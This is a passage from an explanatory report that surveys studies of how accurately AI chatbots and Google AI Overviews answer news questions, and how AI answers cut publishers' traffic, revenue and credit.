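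The multiple-choice format makes the chatbots look more accurate than they would be with real users, who don't provide answer options. Without web search, the models still picked the right answer to 51% to 61% of questions about events after their training, compared with 20% for random guessing among five options. They could evidently rule out unlikely options. When the researchers asked one day's questions without options, accuracy fell by 11 to 13 percentage points for the best systems and by 16 to 17 on average.

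Most errors occurred because the chatbot failed to find the right article, rather than because it misread it. In 39% of errors the chatbot found nothing relevant enough, and in 33% it answered from a different source on the same subject. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), a summary by two of the researchers, gives an example. The BBC's Hindi service had reported that Indians make up 7% of the world's merchant sailors. A chatbot found an English-language industry site that put the share at 10% to 12%, and answered 10%.

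Accuracy was lowest in Hindi, at 79%, compared with 89% to 91% in the other languages. For Hindi questions, the chatbots cited English Wikipedia more than any Hindi news outlet. This supports the view that which sources a chatbot can find matters more than who wrote them, since careful Hindi reporting doesn't help readers if their chatbot never finds it.

The chatbots also did badly when a question contained a small false detail, as often happens when people half-remember a story. Models that had scored 88% to 96% on normal questions fell to between 19% (GPT-5) and 70% (Grok 4).

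The company Forum AI got quite different results with its own benchmark. *Introducing NewsBench* reports that about 30% of chatbot answers contained at least one factual error. Forum AI put 3,136 prompts to four chatbots and had AI judges grade the answers, after adjusting the judges until they agreed with a panel of experts 86% of the time.

| Chatbot | Wrong answers in the February test by Suzgun and colleagues | Answers with a factual error in Forum AI's test |
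|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 4% to 6% | 25% |
| Grok | 5% | 43% |
| Claude | 10% | 41% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-5 in the February test) | 15% | 9% |

ChatGPT did worst of the four in one test and best in the other. The tests may have used different versions of it, but answer length could matter as much. A multiple-choice answer contains one claim, while an ordinary answer contains many. If 2% of claims are wrong and errors are independent, an answer with 5 claims has about a 10% chance of containing an error (1 − 0.98⁵), and one with 25 claims has about a 40% chance (1 − 0.98²⁵). A chatbot that writes long answers can therefore have errors in four times as many of them as one that writes short answers, even if their individual claims are equally accurate.

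Forum AI found flaws in 90% of AI answers about the US midterm elections, counting partisan lean and citations of foreign state-controlled media as well as mistakes. Nearly 36% of election answers contained a factual error, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026).

More people encounter AI in search engines than in chatbots, so the accuracy of search answers may matter more. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, collected Google's AI answers in March and April 2026 and split them into 98,020 claims. The cited pages contradicted 4.1% of the claims. Another 7.0% did not appear in the text the researchers could retrieve, though they may still be true. The average answer contained about 13 claims, so if contradicted claims were spread at random, about 4 in 10 answers would contain at least one.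 They probably cluster in some answers, which would make the true share lower.

The British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Its report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, found that many answers were reliable and that no chatbot repeated the main falsehoods about sensitive subjects such as voter ID. But some chatbots gave outdated information as current, or presented rules from one part of the UK as if they applied to all of it.

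Whether AI answers are accurate enough depends on what people ask. In the EBU's test, 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup had a significant problem other than sourcing, compared with 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake. People who follow the news often want facts that, like the death toll, have changed several times in a week.

### Errors that users notice

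In a Pew Research Center survey of US adults conducted from 24 to 30 August 2026, 57% of those who ever get news from chatbots said they come across inaccurate information at least sometimes (Haner, 2026, *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots*).

That group includes people who only rarely get news this way. Among US adults, 3% often get news from chatbots, 12% sometimes do, 20% rarely do and 65% never do. Since only about 35% ever get news from chatbots, 57% of that group is roughly one in five adults. The share who get news from chatbots at least sometimes rose from 9% in 2025 to 15%.

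Pew's figure is consistent with the 72% who trust AI for news in the nine-country survey, because people can trust a source that is sometimes wrong, as newspaper readers do when they see a correction. Complete trust is harder to justify. In separate BBC research that the EBU's report cites, just over a third of UK adults, and almost half of those under 35, said they completely trust AI to summarise information accurately.

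The 57% also can't tell us how often chatbots are wrong, because people miss real errors and suspect correct answers. Suppose a user reads 100 answers, of which 20 contain an error. She notices 4 of these and wrongly doubts 3 correct answers, so she counts 7 errors and misses 16. A year later the chatbot makes only 10 errors per 100 answers, but she has become more careful, notices 6 of them and again doubts 3 correct answers. She now counts 9 errors and concludes that the chatbot has got worse. (These numbers are invented.)

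People notice errors most easily in subjects they already know, but they mostly ask about unfamiliar ones. The mistakes also look plausible. Forum AI found share prices that were off by a few dollars and market dates that were off by a day. The assistants in the EBU's test refused to answer only 0.5% of questions.

Links to sources may help less than they seem to. *The Rise of AI Search* found in an experiment that people trusted AI search answers more when they came with references, even if the references were wrong or invented. The effect was larger among people with less education.

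### How an AI answer costs a publisher money

Once a parent has learned from an AI answer that the local school is closing, they have little reason to open the newspaper article the answer was based on. The newspaper then can't show them an advertisement or offer them its newsletter or, later, a subscription.

The lost subscriptions can cost more than the lost advertising. Suppose search brings a newspaper 100,000 visits a month, each thousand visits earn €20 from advertising, and one visitor in a thousand subscribes at €100 a year. If AI answers cut those visits by 38%, the newspaper loses €760 in advertising each month, along with 38 new subscribers worth €3,800 a year. The prices are invented, but the 38% comes from an experiment by Agarwal and Sen, described below.

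Google loses less than publishers do. Xu and colleagues found display advertising on at least half of the pages that AI Overviews cited. Google's search advertisements still appeared on results pages with an AI Overview, sometimes above it.

#### Credit and blame

All the questions in the February test came from BBC reports, but Grok 4 cited the BBC in only 28.5% of its answers, Gemini 3 Flash in 6.9%, GPT-5 in 0.2% and Claude 4.5 Sonnet in none. The researchers think much of this difference arises because the BBC forbids AI companies to collect its articles without permission. Publishers that protect their work in this way may also lose credit for it.

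Publishers can also get the blame for mistakes they did not make. In the EBU's test, a Gemini answer included the claim that CBC News had emphasised climate change's role in the Los Angeles fires, but none of the answer's five sources came from CBC. The BBC found that 42% of UK adults would trust a news source less if an AI summary of its reporting contained errors. This both supports and qualifies the access view, because a publisher's name still matters to readers even when the publisher no longer controls what appears under it.

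### How much traffic publishers have lost

Google search traffic to publishers fell by a third in the year to November 2025, according to measurements by the web-analytics company Chartbeat. The figure covers only sites that use Chartbeat and does not separate the effect of AI answers from other causes. The US presidential election was in November 2024, so the comparison may also start from an unusually busy month.

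Other measurements vary widely. The Financial Times has said its search traffic fell by 25% to 30%, a figure the EBU cites. Premium publishers in a survey by the trade association Digital Content Next, which Xu and colleagues cite, had a median fall of 10% over eight weeks in mid-2025 compared with a year earlier. Twice as many reported a fall as a rise.

AI answers can't explain all of the traffic that publishers have lost. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025) looks separately at visits from search and direct visits, in which people go straight to a news site. Direct visits were already falling before Google introduced AI Overviews in May 2024, while visits from search were fairly stable. Since then both have fallen. People who go straight to a news site don't see AI Overviews, so something else must be reducing direct visits. The fall in visits from search also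 has another possible cause, because Google changed how it ranks search results in August 2024.

#### Separating the effect of AI

Agarwal and Sen ran a two-week randomised experiment with 1,000 people to isolate the effect of AI Overviews. Xu and colleagues report that AI Overviews reduced clicks on ordinary search results by 38% and increased searches without a click by 33%. The overviews did not make users more satisfied.

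Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, used Wikipedia instead. Google made AI Overviews standard in the US in May 2024 but only started doing so in the EU in 2025, so they could compare about 500,000 English articles with their German versions, whose readers mostly had no AI Overviews.

After the launch, the average English article's monthly visits from search fell from 4,222 to 3,559, or by 16%. But visits to the German versions also fell, from 624.5 to 556.8. Dividing one change by the other removes the decline that both had in common:

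(3,559 / 4,222) / (556.8 / 624.5) ≈ 0.945.

English articles thus got about 5.5% fewer visits than if they had followed the German trend. The comparison with French gives 4.8%. Attributing the whole 16% to AI would overstate its effect about threefold, and the same mistake is possible with Chartbeat's figure. An earlier version of the study put the effect at about 15%, a figure Xu and colleagues still quote.

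The 5% is diluted because only about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the US. If the whole effect came from American readers, their visits fell by 12% to 14%. Many of their searches also produced no AI Overview, which dilutes the figure further. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan add that Agarwal and Sen's volunteers were relatively active internet users and that ordinary publishers may lose more than Wikipedia does. Google leaves AI Overviews off some breaking stories, which should limit the damage to news publishers.

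Some sites may even gain from AI Overviews. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite research that found Reddit, which AI Overviews often link to, received more comments after they launched. Earlier studies found that Google News brought publishers more readers than it took, but it showed headlines and links, which rarely answer a question fully. This evidence supports the access view fairly well. AI answers take readers away, and how many depends on whether the search engine gives a site a prominent link.

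News executives expect Google search traffic to fall by a further 43% over three years, according to a Reuters Institute survey that Stanford HAI mentions. This is a forecast by people with reason to worry, so it can't be added to the measured losses. It implies a fall of about 17% a year (0.83³ ≈ 0.57), half the pace that Chartbeat measured.

### Who decides which searches get an AI answer

For *The Rise of AI Search*, Sinan Aral, Haiwen Li and Rui Zuo of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran the same 12,000 search queries across 243 countries in 2024 and 2025. Because the queries did not change, any difference between the two years must come from Google's decisions or technology, not from changes in what people search for.

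In the US, the share of these queries with an AI answer rose from 42% to 67%. The largest change was for queries about Covid, where the share rose from 1% to 66% worldwide from one year to the next. Google never announced this change. The researchers link it to President Trump's decision to end federal efforts against online misinformation on his first day back in office in January 2025. Two snapshots can't prove that link, and Google may instead have become more confident in its system. Only half of the Covid answers showed any references, compared with 92% of the others.

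The share of queries that returned AI answers also varied by country. It was above 55% in most countries, but only 7.4% in Iceland and zero in France, Turkey, China and Cuba.

Xu and colleagues found AI Overviews for only 13.7% of 55,393 trending US queries in 2026. Overviews appeared for 64.7% of questions and 9.5% of other queries, which implies that only about 8% of the trending queries were questions. The low overall share therefore doesn't mean that Google had cut back. Overviews were also much less common for politically sensitive subjects, so someone who types a politician's name will see far fewer AI answers than someone who asks how a new tax works.

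This is the clearest support here for the view that access matters more than authorship. One company changed what people in more than 200 countries read first, and no newsroom's AI policy could have made a difference.

The two studies disagree about which publishers benefit. Aral and colleagues found that AI answers cite sources with low credibility more often than ordinary search results do. Xu and colleagues found the opposite, using a finer measure of credibility and different queries. Aral and colleagues also found that AI answers link more to the thousand most visited websites and less to smaller ones, which would hurt local newspapers most.

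### What readers gain

AI answers can also leave people better informed. *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes research on the 2024 British general election. In its experiments, people who asked a chatbot about political issues learned about as much as people who searched the web. The researchers concluded that the shift to AI may not lead more people to believe political misinformation. This is good evidence that chatbots can inform people about as well as web search does, but not that chatbots are better.

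Aral and colleagues cite two experiments in which AI search halved the time people needed for a task. Accuracy was similar when the AI was right, but people relied on the AI too much when it was wrong.

The evidence that AI reaches people who avoid the news is weaker. Marianne Aubin Le Quéré, a researcher quoted in Columbia Journalism Review, thinks well-designed chatbots could help young people who find the news overwhelming and negative. But in the Digital News Report, the people who followed the news most closely were the most likely to use chatbots for it.

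In *AI's got news for you*, a report from the British think tank IPPR, Powell and Jung (2026) argue that AI could still benefit news but is beginning to erode the financial incentives to produce it. Aubin Le Quéré found that when people searched for, say, crime statistics in a county with little local news, Google's AI Overviews were shorter and less specific, and relied heavily on large databases. Control over access can determine who profits from local reporting, but it doesn't ensure that the reporting gets done.
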